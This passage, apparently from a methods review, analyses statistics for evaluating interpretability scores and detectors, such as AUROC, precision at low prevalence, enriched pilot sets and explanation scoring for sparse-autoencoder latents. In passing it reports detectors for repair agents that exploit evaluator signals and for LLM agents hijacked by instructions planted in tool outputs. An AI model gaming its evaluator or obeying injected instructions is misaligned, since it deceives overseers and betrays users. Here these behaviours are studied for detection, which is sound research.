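Statistics that depend on these extremes are unstable. Removing the largest latent from a sample of 240 cut a variance ratio from 42.1 to 7.2, while the ratio of medians did not change. Noël also calculated the share of latents with effects above the 99th percentile of a control dictionary. If the control latents count as negatives, this share is recall at an FPR of 1%. With about 200 latents, its interval was wide (4.2% to 39.6%) because the two or three largest control latents determine the 99th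 percentile.

Noël argues for reporting a jackknife curve instead of the mean or the variance ratio. A jackknife recomputes a statistic after leaving items out of the sample, and the curve shows how the result changes as the most influential latents are removed. A bootstrap is less informative here because it treats the extreme latents as ordinary draws from a population. In a sample of 240, the largest latent is missing from 37% of bootstrap resamples and appears two or more times in 26%, and the bootstrap combines these very different results into one interval.

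The same check works for a ranking. Suppose 2,000 labelled latents include ten positives, at ranks 1, 2, 8, 20, 45, 90, 150, 300, 600 and 1,200. Removing the highest-ranked positives one at a time gives:

| Positives removed | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| The first | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| The first two | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Two latents account for most of the average precision of 0.28, which is a reason to be cautious about that figure. But the curve cannot replace a confidence interval, because removing positives from a sample gives no information about the positives the sample missed.

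Noël's main result is that the labels depend on where each latent is ablated. A latent fires on many tokens, and researchers usually ablate it at the token where it fires most strongly, but that token can differ between dictionaries. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights so that each latent could be matched across all six. In one decomposition, differences between tokens for the same latent made up 67.4% of the variance in measured effects. Measuring all six SAEs at the same tokens reduced the share of variance due to latents behaving differently across SAEs from 7.6% to about zero in one model, and from 11.9% to 2.4% in another.

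If a positive is any latent whose effect exceeds some threshold, the same latent can be positive at one token and negative at another. The resulting label errors matter more when positives are rare. If 1% of negatives were labelled positive, a sample of 10,000 randomly chosen latents would include about 100 false positives alongside 50 real ones. Labelling more latents would not help, because the number of false positives would grow at the same rate. Measuring each latent at several tokens could reduce the errors.

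### A benchmark whose AUROC settled at 40 cases

In *AuditRepairBench*, a benchmark for AI agents that repair software, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a much smaller sample is enough. Their detector looks for agents that use signals from their evaluator when choosing a repair. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on 79 cases collected by two groups of annotators. Hu and colleagues then drew random subsets of 20, 40, 60 and 79 cases and found that the AUROC stabilized at about 40 cases, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.03 over 100 draws.

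The stable mean is weak evidence that 40 cases are enough, since the expected AUROC is the same at any sample size. The standard deviation underestimates sampling error because the subsets come from the same 79 cases and overlap heavily. With all 79 cases, every draw is identical, so the standard deviation is zero. If half of a fresh set of 40 cases were positive, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a standard error of 0.07.

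The annotators also searched for these cases, whereas a researcher who sampled 40 latents at random from the dictionary would find no positives 82% of the time.

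## How enriched pilot sets overstate performance, and how to correct for it

Searching for positives is often the only practical way to collect enough of them. Finding 50 of the example dictionary's 82 positives by random testing would take about 10,000 labels. A researcher who tests only latents that look promising might find 50 in 200 tests and then compare them with 50 negatives. These 100 latents form an enriched pilot set, a small evaluation set with a larger share of positives than the full dictionary.

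A score can look better on an enriched pilot set than it will on the dictionary for three reasons. Positives are much more common in the pilot, the pilot's latents may be easier to tell apart than the dictionary's, and the researcher may use the same latents both to choose a score and to report how good it is.

### Prevalence in the pilot

To isolate the effect of prevalence, suppose the 50 positives and 50 negatives are random draws from the dictionary's positives and negatives. The score with an AUROC of 0.95 then has the same average AUROC in the pilot. At the threshold where recall is 0.5 and the FPR is 0.01, it flags an average of 25 positives and 0.5 negatives, so precision is about 0.98. In the full dictionary, the same threshold gives a precision of only 0.20, because there are 199 negatives for every positive instead of one.

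Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this gap on real scores. Their detectors use the record of an AI agent's tool calls to classify whether instructions planted in a tool's output have redirected the agent. The test set held 831 attacks and 825 other records. One detector, a logistic regression, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it flagged 77.1% of the attacks and 19.2% of the other records, which gives a precision of about 0.80 on the test set. If 2% of records were attacks, the same rates would give a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

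The figure for 2% is calculated from the measured rates, so it holds only if attacks and harmless sessions in real use score like those in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

### Hard negatives

A pilot's negatives may also be easier to reject than the dictionary's. Suppose 2% of the dictionary's negatives, or 326 latents, are hard negatives with the same score distribution as the positives. They might be latents that fire on refusals without causing them. A pilot filled with clear-cut negatives contains none of these.

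| | Pilot | Dictionary, no hard negatives | Dictionary, 2% hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| True finds | 25 | 41 | 41 |
| False finds | 0.5 | 163 | 323 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Half of the hard negatives pass the threshold, which adds 163 false positives. The other negatives add about as many, although there are 49 times as many of them. AUROC falls only from 0.95 to 0.94 because it averages over all negatives, and only 2% of them are hard (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.94). A researcher who tested the top 100 latents would find 17 positives instead of 31.

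A pilot is less likely to miss the hard negatives if its negatives are drawn at random, but a random sample of 50 would still include no hard ones 36% of the time.

Abbasi and colleagues' test set included 225 hard negatives, harmless records written to resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of them, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless records. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all the negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. The choice of negatives can therefore change precision by a factor of three at the same prevalence and threshold.

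Link prediction shows how little AUROC reacts to the hardest negatives. The task is to rank pairs of nodes in a network by how likely they are to become connected. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla, 2015) examines a scientific collaboration network with 148.2 million negatives, pairs that never became connected. The hardest to reject are pairs that already share a neighbour, since new links tend to form between nearby nodes. Removing all of these pairs from the test set, about 215,000 or 0.14% of the negatives, changed the AUROC by only 0.2% for two quite different predictors. Yang and colleagues nevertheless consider these pairs the most important negatives to rank correctly.

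Selective sampling can still move AUROC a long way if it changes the mix of negatives enough. For a contest on the Kaggle platform, the organisers had built a test set with roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives at each distance between nodes. Yang and colleagues applied the same sampling to their own networks and compared it with random sampling:

| Network and predictor | AUROC, random sampling | AUROC, contest sampling |
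|---|---|---|
| Facebook, PropFlow | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Collaboration, PropFlow | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Collaboration, preferential attachment | 0.79 | 0.88 |

On the collaboration network, the better predictor under random sampling became the worse one.

### Obvious positives and preselected latents

The choice of positives matters just as much. Researchers often identify promising latents from the texts they fire on, and many scores use the same activations, so the positives they find are the ones that already score high. Suppose the pilot's positives all come from the top half of the dictionary's positives, as ranked by the score with an AUROC of 0.95. Against random negatives, that score would have an AUROC of 0.997 in the pilot. A threshold that caught half of the pilot's positives would catch only a quarter of the dictionary's.

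A poor score can also look good in a pilot whose positives and negatives come from different sources. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors used only word frequencies and had an AUROC of 0.999 on the synthetic benchmark they trained it on, where each kind of record came from its own template. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.520. Something similar could happen if a researcher took positives from published lists of latents and negatives from random draws. Published latents probably fire often, while a random draw includes dead latents, so a score that tracked only how often a latent fires would separate the two groups.

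Preselection can also lower AUROC. If a researcher tested only the top 300 latents by the score with an AUROC of 0.95, about 47 of them would be positive, a prevalence of 16% instead of 0.5%. But the score's AUROC within those 300 would be only 0.76, because the remaining negatives score like positives. Without knowing how a filter relates to the score, one can't tell whether the AUROC on filtered latents is higher or lower than the AUROC on the full dictionary.

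### Refusal latents that passed two filters

Khan and colleagues preselected latents in this way from dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 when they tested whether decoder geometry predicts steerability. For each latent, they subtracted the share of neutral texts on which it fired from the share of safety-related prompts on which it fired, and kept the 300 latents with the largest differences. They then clamped each of the 300 at a reference strength and dropped those that barely changed the model's output probabilities, which left 75 to 300 latents, less than 1% of each dictionary.

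The AUROCs of 0.610 to 0.822 therefore support only the claim that, among latents that already look relevant to refusal, those in dense decoder neighbourhoods tend to need less steering. If a researcher plans to apply the same two filters and then rank the remaining latents by geometry, the filtered set is the right population and its prevalence needs no correction.

Even for that use, the AUROCs leave out some negatives. Khan and colleagues excluded latents that never raised refusals by ten percentage points at any strength they tried, which removed 46 of 100 in one experiment. When they included these latents in rank correlations between neighbour density and the strength needed, the correlation weakened in all five Gemma experiments with a reported AUROC, in one case from −0.51 to −0.22. Including them would probably lower the AUROCs too. On another model, Qwen3-8B, the unresponsive latents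 even tended to have denser neighbourhoods than the responsive ones.

The experiments don't show how many latents in the full dictionary are steerable, or whether geometry separates those latents from the thousands that have nothing to do with refusal. Khan and colleagues' explanation of the effect is a reason to doubt that it does. Steering along one latent's direction also pushes along its neighbours' directions, which helps when the neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the refusal direction as the neighbours of other latents. A dictionary probably also contains dense neighbourhoods of latents for, say, programming syntax or place names. Those latents would be hard negatives because they would score high on density but do nothing for refusal.

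Even if the best AUROC, 0.822, carried over to a dictionary in which 0.5% of latents were steerable, rarity alone would make precision low. Precision at recall 0.5 would be under 3% if the scores followed the equal-width normal distributions used in earlier sections.

The filter may also have been less selective than it appears. In the experiment that gave 0.822, 59 of the 75 latents never fired on 99 prompts from the pool used for selection. If the selection used those prompts, the 59 latents cannot have had a positive contrast score, and they made the top 300 only because fewer than 300 latents had one.

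### Choosing a score and reporting it on the same latents

Suppose a researcher tries ten scores on the pilot of 50 positives and 50 negatives, and all ten have a true AUROC of 0.75. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten estimates would average about 0.825. With ten scores at each of four layers, the highest of the 40 would average about 0.855. Scores tested on the same latents make similar errors, so the actual overstatement would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

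Choosing a threshold on the pilot has the same effect. If the researcher sets it just above the highest-scoring negative, precision in the pilot is 100% by construction. But on average, one in 51 of the dictionary's negatives scores above the highest of 50 random negatives, which produces 320 false positives.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) describe such choices openly in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied an SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on a model that predicts protein structures, and looked for latents that a language model could interpret. In each trial, the language model saw five protein fragments, four of which activated the latent, and had to pick out the one that did not. A latent passed if the language model was right at least half the time. The score they tested was stability, the similarity between a latent's decoder direction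 and its closest match in SAEs trained from other random seeds.

Jedryszek and Crook first compared the most and least stable latents with similar firing frequencies and found no difference. A broader sample did show a correlation, partly because latents for single amino acids are both stable and easy to interpret. They then drew 150 latents from the 20th to 60th percentiles of firing frequency, where stability had looked most useful on a measure based on existing annotations. Of the 141 latents that passed an initial screen, 17 (12%) passed the judge's test. Seventeen latents had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of those passed, a hit rate of 53% and a lift of 4.4 over the 12% base rate. Jedryszek and Crook warn that the stability results come from "a band chosen with knowledge of where stability helps".

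The annotation-based measure covers 12,204 latents across 21 layers, so it shows how much the choice of band matters. Keeping only stable latents multiplied the share of interpretable ones by 1.97 in the chosen band and by 1.47 over all latents. Among the 20% of latents that fire most often, the factor was about 1, so selecting for stability made almost no difference.

A simpler score had an average precision of 0.77 on the same 141 latents, compared with 0.40 for stability. For each latent, the score is the most common amino acid's share of the protein positions where the latent fires. Jedryszek and Crook call the comparison exploratory because they proposed the score after seeing that it tracked the judge's accuracy on this panel. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.12 to 0.54, accounts for the sampling of latents but not for choosing the score after seeing the results. The advantage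 may also depend on this particular judge, since a rule that used only amino-acid composition was slightly more accurate than the judge at picking out the odd fragment.

This objection applies less to the two cut-offs of 0.5, because Jedryszek and Crook fixed them in advance. A stability cut-off of 0.6 would have raised the hit rate to 64%.

### Ranking a positive against sampled negatives

Research on recommender systems often uses test sets similar to enriched pilots. A recommender ranks a catalogue of items for each user and is scored on how high it places an item the user is known to have chosen. To save computation, many papers rank that item against only about 100 random others. Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)* that this sampling leaves AUROC correct on average but can reverse which of two recommenders scores higher on measures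 that emphasise the top of the list.

Their example has three recommenders, five users and 10,000 items, with one relevant item per user. They computed average precision over the whole catalogue, then against 99 random irrelevant items, averaged over 1,000 repetitions:

| Recommender | Ranks of the relevant item | AUROC | Average precision, all items | Average precision, 99 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
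| A | 100 for every user | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.630 |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0.555 | 0.010 | 0.336 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.843 | 0.101 | 0.325 |

C is ten times better than A and B on the full catalogue but the worst of the three on the samples. AUROC is the same on the catalogue and the samples.

Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, derives the reason. If the relevant item is at rank r among N items, a random irrelevant item outranks it with probability (r − 1)/(N − 1). With n sampled items, the number that outrank it is binomial, so

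average sampled rank = 1 + n(r − 1)/(N − 1).

AUROC falls by the same amount for each place the relevant item drops in the ranking, so averaging over samples gives the right answer. Average precision with one relevant item is 1 divided by the item's rank, so it doesn't change linearly with rank. Recommender A ranks the relevant item 100th, for a true average precision of 0.01. But in 37% of samples, none of the 99 sampled items outranks the relevant one, and the average precision for those samples is 1.

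When the relevant item is ranked against a single sampled item, it can only come first or second. The average of any measure is then a linear function of the true rank, so every measure that distinguishes first place from second orders recommenders exactly as AUROC does. Researchers choose average precision because it emphasizes the top of the list, but it loses that emphasis as the sample shrinks.

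Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the error is a bias. In Krichene and Rendle's experiment with real recommenders and movie ratings, the sampled measures picked the worst recommender as the best. They propose estimating the full rank from the sampled rank r̃ before computing the measure:

estimated rank = 1 + (N − 1)(r̃ − 1)/n.

Each sampled item that outranks the relevant one then counts as (N − 1)/n items, which is 101 in the example. This correction and more elaborate ones made the estimates noisier but identified the better recommender more often. They still can't recover information missing from the sample. For recommender A, a sampled rank of 1 still gives an estimated rank of 1, so the corrected average precision still averages about 0.38, although the true value is 0.01.

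Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this a "blind spot" at the top of the list. If the relevant item ranks first in the sample, they keep doubling the sample size until another item outranks it or the sample reaches a preset limit. The extra computation goes to the cases where a small sample is uninformative.

Krichene and Rendle mainly advise researchers to avoid sampling. This is easy when the score is quick to compute, as neighbour density is, because a researcher can rank each known positive against all 16,384 latents instead of 50 chosen negatives.

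### Reweighting precision to the dictionary's prevalence

The simplest correction keeps the pilot's recall and FPR and replaces its prevalence:

1. Fix a threshold without using the pilot's labels.
2. Measure recall among the pilot's positives and the FPR among its negatives.
3. Calculate p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR), the earlier formula for precision, with the dictionary's prevalence as p.

Siblini and colleagues proposed a calibrated measure, prevalence-weighted average precision, which is average precision computed with the reweighted precision at every threshold. For Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression, this measure is 0.232 at a prevalence of 2%.

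One could instead throw away positives until the pilot has the right prevalence, but this wastes labels. With 825 negatives, reaching a prevalence of 2% means keeping only 17 of the 831 attacks. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the interval for the logistic regression at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting.

Reweighting assumes that positives and negatives in the pilot score like those in the full dictionary. It corrects for prevalence, but not for missing hard negatives or overly obvious positives. It also requires enough negatives to measure the FPR. With 50 negatives and a true FPR of 0.01, the pilot has a 61% chance of containing no false positives, which makes the reweighted precision 1. With one false positive, the measured FPR is 0.02 and the reweighted precision is 0.11. A pilot of this size can't produce the true precision of 0.20,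 which lies between these two values.

### Using the scores of unlabelled latents

When every latent has a score, the researcher can do without the pilot's negatives. The bottom of the precision formula is just the share of all latents above the threshold. Call it S, and

precision = p · recall / S.

In the dictionary without hard negatives, 204 of the 16,384 latents pass the threshold, so S is 1.25% and precision is 0.005 × 0.5 / 0.0125 = 0.20. With the 326 hard negatives, 364 latents pass, S is 2.2% and precision is 0.11. This works without labelling or even recognising the hard negatives, because each one that passes the threshold raises S. If scoring each latent takes a model run, a random sample of scored but unlabelled latents is enough to estimate S.

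This estimate still assumes that the pilot's positives are representative, since recall is measured on them. If they are easier to detect than typical positives, the estimates of recall and precision will both be too high. The estimate also depends on p, and any relative error in p produces the same relative error in precision. If 2,000 random labels include ten positives, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, so estimated precision ranges from 0.10 to 0.37. Researchers without random labels can at least report precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

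### Labelling a random sample

Labeling a random sample of latents from the full dictionary gives an estimate of prevalence and a natural mix of negatives, which the researcher can combine with the pilot's positives. If hard negatives made up 2% of the dictionary, a sample of 500 latents would contain about ten of them. At the threshold used here, about ten of the sample's negatives would pass, compared with five if there were no hard negatives. Ten false positives are too few to estimate the FPR precisely, but the labels show which kinds of latent cause them.

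For this to work, the sample must come from the same population as the eventual search. If the search will include dead latents, the sample must include them too. A random sample doesn't correct for obvious positives, because the pilot still supplies nearly all the positives. The sample would contain only two or three of its own and would require 400,000 completions.

### Weighting latents by how likely they were to enter the sample

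A more general method allows the researcher to favour promising latents, provided the chance of selecting each one is known. If latent i had probability qᵢ of entering the labelled set, it receives a weight of 1/qᵢ. Precision is then

(total weight of the positives above the threshold) / (total weight of all labelled latents above the threshold).

Recall and the FPR use weighted counts in the same way. In the balanced pilot, each positive had a 50/82 chance of being sampled and each negative a 50/16,302 chance, so a positive counts as 1.64 latents and a negative as 326. With 25 true finds and one false find, weighted precision is 41 / (41 + 326) = 0.11, which matches the result of reweighting by prevalence. The weight of 326 serves the same purpose as the factor of 101 in Krichene and Rendle's correction.

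Weighting requires every latent in the population to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Khan and colleagues excluded latents outside their top 300, and Jedryszek and Crook excluded those outside a frequency band, so weighting can't extend their results to the full dictionaries. Hand-picked latents don't meet the requirement either, because nobody knows how likely each one was to be picked.

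Known probabilities make it possible to concentrate labels near the top of the list. Suppose a researcher ranks the dictionary with the 0.95 score, divides the list into three parts and labels a random 100 latents in each:

| Places in the list | Latents | Labelled | Weight | Positives found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 204 | 204 | 100 | 2.04 | 20 |
| 205 to 1,000 | 796 | 100 | 7.96 | 2.8 |
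| 1,001 to 16,384 | 15,384 | 100 | 154 | 0.12 |

These 300 labels give an estimated precision of 0.20 in the top 204, with a standard error of about 0.03. A simple random sample of 300 would include fewer than four latents from the top 204, too few to estimate precision there well. The estimate also remains valid if the dictionary contains hard negatives, because the researcher labels whichever latents score near the top.

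Recall is much harder to estimate from these labels. The last part of the list contains about 19 of the 82 positives, and there is roughly a 12% chance that at least one of them is among the 100 labelled latents. If none is, the estimated number of positives in the dictionary is about 63 and the estimated recall at place 204 is 0.65, compared with a true value of 0.5. If one is, it counts as 154 positives, and the estimated recall is 0.19. Weighted estimates are correct on average over many samples, but in any one sample a single latent with a large weight can dominate the estimate. Labelling more of the lower part reduces the weights there but leaves fewer labels for the top.

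### Separating the choice from the report

None of these weights corrects for choosing the best of several scores, layers or thresholds on the pilot. To correct for this, the researcher can split the labelled latents at random, choose on one part and report the result on the other. In the example of ten scores with a true AUROC of 0.75, the chosen score would then have an AUROC of 0.75 on average on the second part. Splitting leaves fewer positives in each part, which widens the interval. With few positives, it may be better to fix a single score and threshold in advance and use all the labels to evaluate them.

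Latents with almost the same decoder direction also have to stay in the same part of the split, because otherwise the second part partly repeats the first. Jedryszek and Crook merged directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 before drawing their panel, and a researcher could do the same before splitting a pilot.

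## Testing one latent at a time against labelled inputs

Researchers label inputs instead of latents to find out what a single latent responds to. Positives are rare here too, because a latent is inactive on most inputs and most concepts are uncommon.

### Scoring an explanation

An explanation is a short description of the inputs that make a latent fire, such as "dogs". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits the methods that 19 studies used to score explanations into one framework. A vector a holds the latent's activation on each input, and a second vector c records whether each input contains the concept in the explanation, according to human raters, an existing dataset or a model. Every evaluation is then a function s(a, c). The framework also covers neurons and linear probes, and the paper calls all of these "units". For measures that need yes-or-no values,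 a unit counts as active on a chosen fraction of the inputs, those where its activation is highest.

Either vector can serve as the label. In the paper's standard versions, the activation is the label and the concept is the score, because an explanation predicts when the unit will fire. Recall is then the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. The paper's "inverse" versions use the activation as the score and the concept as the label. AxBench's AUROCs are inverse, since AxBench evaluates the latent as a detector of the concept.

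A small example shows how explanations can go wrong. A unit sees six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and fires on the first three:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the latent is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. For a latent that is active on exactly the inputs containing pets, only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than every other candidate, because recall scores the overly broad "animal" just as high, and precision does the same for the overly narrow "dog" and "cat".

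### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two tests of a measure, both starting from the correct concept vector. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many positives, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A useful measure should fall in both tests. They rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1 and count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001. To pass, a measure must fall for more than 90% of units in each test, both on real units and on simulated ones whose activations match a concept exactly.

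The real units came from eight settings in image and language models. The table gives the share of them for which each of the 18 measures fell:

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | inconclusive |
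| WPMI | 96% | 59% | inconclusive |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Pearson, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | fail |
| Inverse AUROC | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fail |
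| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 80% | 60% | fail |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) compares how strongly the concept is present in active inputs with how common it is overall. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

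### Why AUROC fails

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, and an explanation covers those 1,000 plus another 1,000 on which the latent is silent. The latent's activation is the label, and the explanation's prediction is the score. Half of the inputs the explanation covers are silent, so average precision is 0.5. Each active input outranks 98,000 of the 99,000 silent inputs and ties with the other 1,000. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (98,000 + 500)/99,000 = 0.995.

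The simulated units show how this depends on how often the unit fires. The table gives the fall in each measure:

| Active inputs | AUROC, extra labels | AUPRC, extra labels | Inverse AUROC, missing labels | Inverse AUPRC, missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.084 | 0.50 | 0.026 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

The published AUROC figures in the second column are about one and a half times the values from the paper's formula (0.056, 0.005 and 0.0005). Both sets shrink roughly tenfold each time the unit becomes ten times rarer.

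Swapping the roles moves the failure to the other test. If a latent fires on all cats and the label is "black cat", the other cats are false positives. They may be half of the inputs the latent flags, but they are a tiny share of the negatives. An error that halves the precision of whichever vector is the score barely changes AUROC. An error that halves its recall lowers AUROC by 0.25, however rare the positives are.

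AUROC always falls by some amount, so with perfect labels and unlimited inputs it would still score the right explanation higher. The cut-off of 0.001 is somewhat arbitrary. The simulated AUROC passes the extra-labels test at a frequency of 1% and fails at 0.1%, and a lower cut-off would only move the failure to rarer units. But sampling error can easily hide a fall of 0.005, since even with 100 positives, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02.

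Real over-broad explanations may be a little easier to detect than random ones. For the output neurons of one image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. AUROC then fell for 52% of the neurons, compared with 17% for the random labels, which is still far from reliable.

The doubtful result for inverse AUPRC matters little for SAEs because the measure failed only for simulated units that were active on half of all inputs. For those units, doubling the labels makes nearly every input positive, so any ranking has an average precision close to 1. A sparse latent is active on far fewer inputs, so AUPRC works with either vector as the score.

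### Units with known concepts

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function is known, such as a classifier's output neurons, and used each measure to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation. They evaluated how well each measure ranked the correct pairs above the others, using AUPRC because nearly all pairs are incorrect. Pearson correlation had the highest average AUPRC (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC itself (0.84), F1 and IoU (0.81), AUROC (0.77) and inverse AUROC (0.76).

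The ranking of the measures varied. On units trained to represent attributes of birds, inverse AUROC reached 0.90, compared with 0.89 for Pearson correlation and 0.67 for AUPRC. Adding 1 to every activation of these units cut the result for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04 but left the other measures unchanged. Pearson correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the averages first. Most of these comparisons used output neurons or units trained on named concepts, so they are weaker evidence about SAE latents than the two tests, whose results follow largely from arithmetic.

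### Top-and-random sampling

Labelling thousands of inputs for every latent is expensive, so many evaluations oversample the inputs that activate it most strongly. In top-and-random sampling, half the inputs come from the top of the activation range and half are chosen at random. OpenAI researchers used this method in 2023 to score explanations of a language model's neurons.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. On this sample, Pearson correlation fell for only 60% of real units in the extra-labels test, although it passes both tests on a uniform sample. If a latent fires on 1% of inputs, the extra labels also fall on about 1% of inputs, and 25 random inputs contain none of them 78% of the time. The evaluation then gives the same score to a correct explanation and to one that covers twice as many inputs as it should. In the simulation,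 the score fell in 23% of trials at a frequency of 1% and in 3% at 0.1%, which closely matches this calculation.

According to the paper, correcting for the uneven sampling can remove the bias, much as weighting does for enriched sets of latents. But the correction cannot supply the missing inputs, so in the 78% of samples without an extra label, no choice of weights would show that the explanation is too broad.

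A more direct remedy is to look at inputs that the explanation covers. For example, a model can generate texts that fit the explanation, and the fraction on which the latent fires measures precision. Combining this with recall from the top activations gives an F1. Many studies that generate inputs treat all other inputs as negatives, even though some contain the concept. These missing labels barely change inverse AUROC or the mean activation difference, which makes both measures convenient for such studies. For the same reason, both barely change when an explanation is too narrow.

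### Detection and fuzzing on balanced sets

Detection and fuzzing are common scores for explanations of SAE latents, and both ask a language model for yes-or-no judgements. In detection, the model reads the explanation and picks out the texts that fit it. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores, using AUROC for both. Its detection sets contain the ten texts that activate the latent most and ten random texts on which it is silent. The label is whether the latent fires, and the score is the model's answer. Because the answers are yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and 1 − FPR.

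A balanced set hides how much ordinary text an explanation wrongly covers. Take a latent that fires on one token in 1,000. If its firings are independent, about 3% of 32-token texts contain one. Suppose the explanation leads the model to flag 90% of the active items and 5% of the silent ones:

| Items | Active share | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 50% | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| 32-token texts | 3% | 0.925 | 0.37 |
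| Single tokens | 0.1% | 0.925 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the explanation covers about 50 times as many tokens as the latent fires on, but it would look nearly perfect to a reader who saw only the results on the balanced set.

Ten silent texts are also too few to measure the FPR, because at a true FPR of 5%, a set of ten has a 60% chance of containing no false positives. The ten positives all come from the top of the activation range, so the score does not show whether the explanation fits the latent's weaker activations.

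### How much scores change when the examples change

Scores from so few texts can also be unstable. For a few hundred latents in SAEs for two language models, van der Ben and colleagues drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated each latent most, and repeated this five times. Each time, a language model wrote a new explanation from the ten texts, and the explanation was scored. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means that redrawing the texts does not change the scores, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor.

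| Score | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | −0.01 | −0.08 |

In simulation, a language model predicts the latent's activations from the explanation, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real values. Purity is the average precision from ranking examples by the latent's activation, with a language model labelling whether the concept is present in each. Purity's poor result shows that replacing AUROC with a precision-recall measure does not make a small sample reliable.

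For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents on one draw of test texts overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. One latent's simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729 even though its five explanations were nearly identical. Rewording an explanation while keeping the same texts changed scores much less, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.93 for detection and simulation. Redrawing the texts accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores, and the choice between three SAE designs for only a few per cent.

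The draws of texts seem to have differed systematically as well as by chance. In Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all the latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. With 239 latents, independent random draws should move that average by only about 0.02.

The average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, and within each draw the standard deviation across latents was only 0.05 to 0.06. With ten positives and ten negatives, one changed answer moves a latent's score by 0.05, so a single judgement can matter as much as the typical difference between latents.

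### Finding a latent for a given concept

Researchers also work in the other direction, starting from a concept and looking for the latent that detects it best. AxBench tests this on its nearly balanced sets, which hold about 72 texts per concept. Wu and colleagues also report F1 after adding 3,600 negatives, which lowers prevalence to about 1%. They use the threshold that gives the highest F1. The table averages their results over the benchmark's four sites:

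| Method | AUROC | F1, balanced | F1, about 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Language-model judge | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
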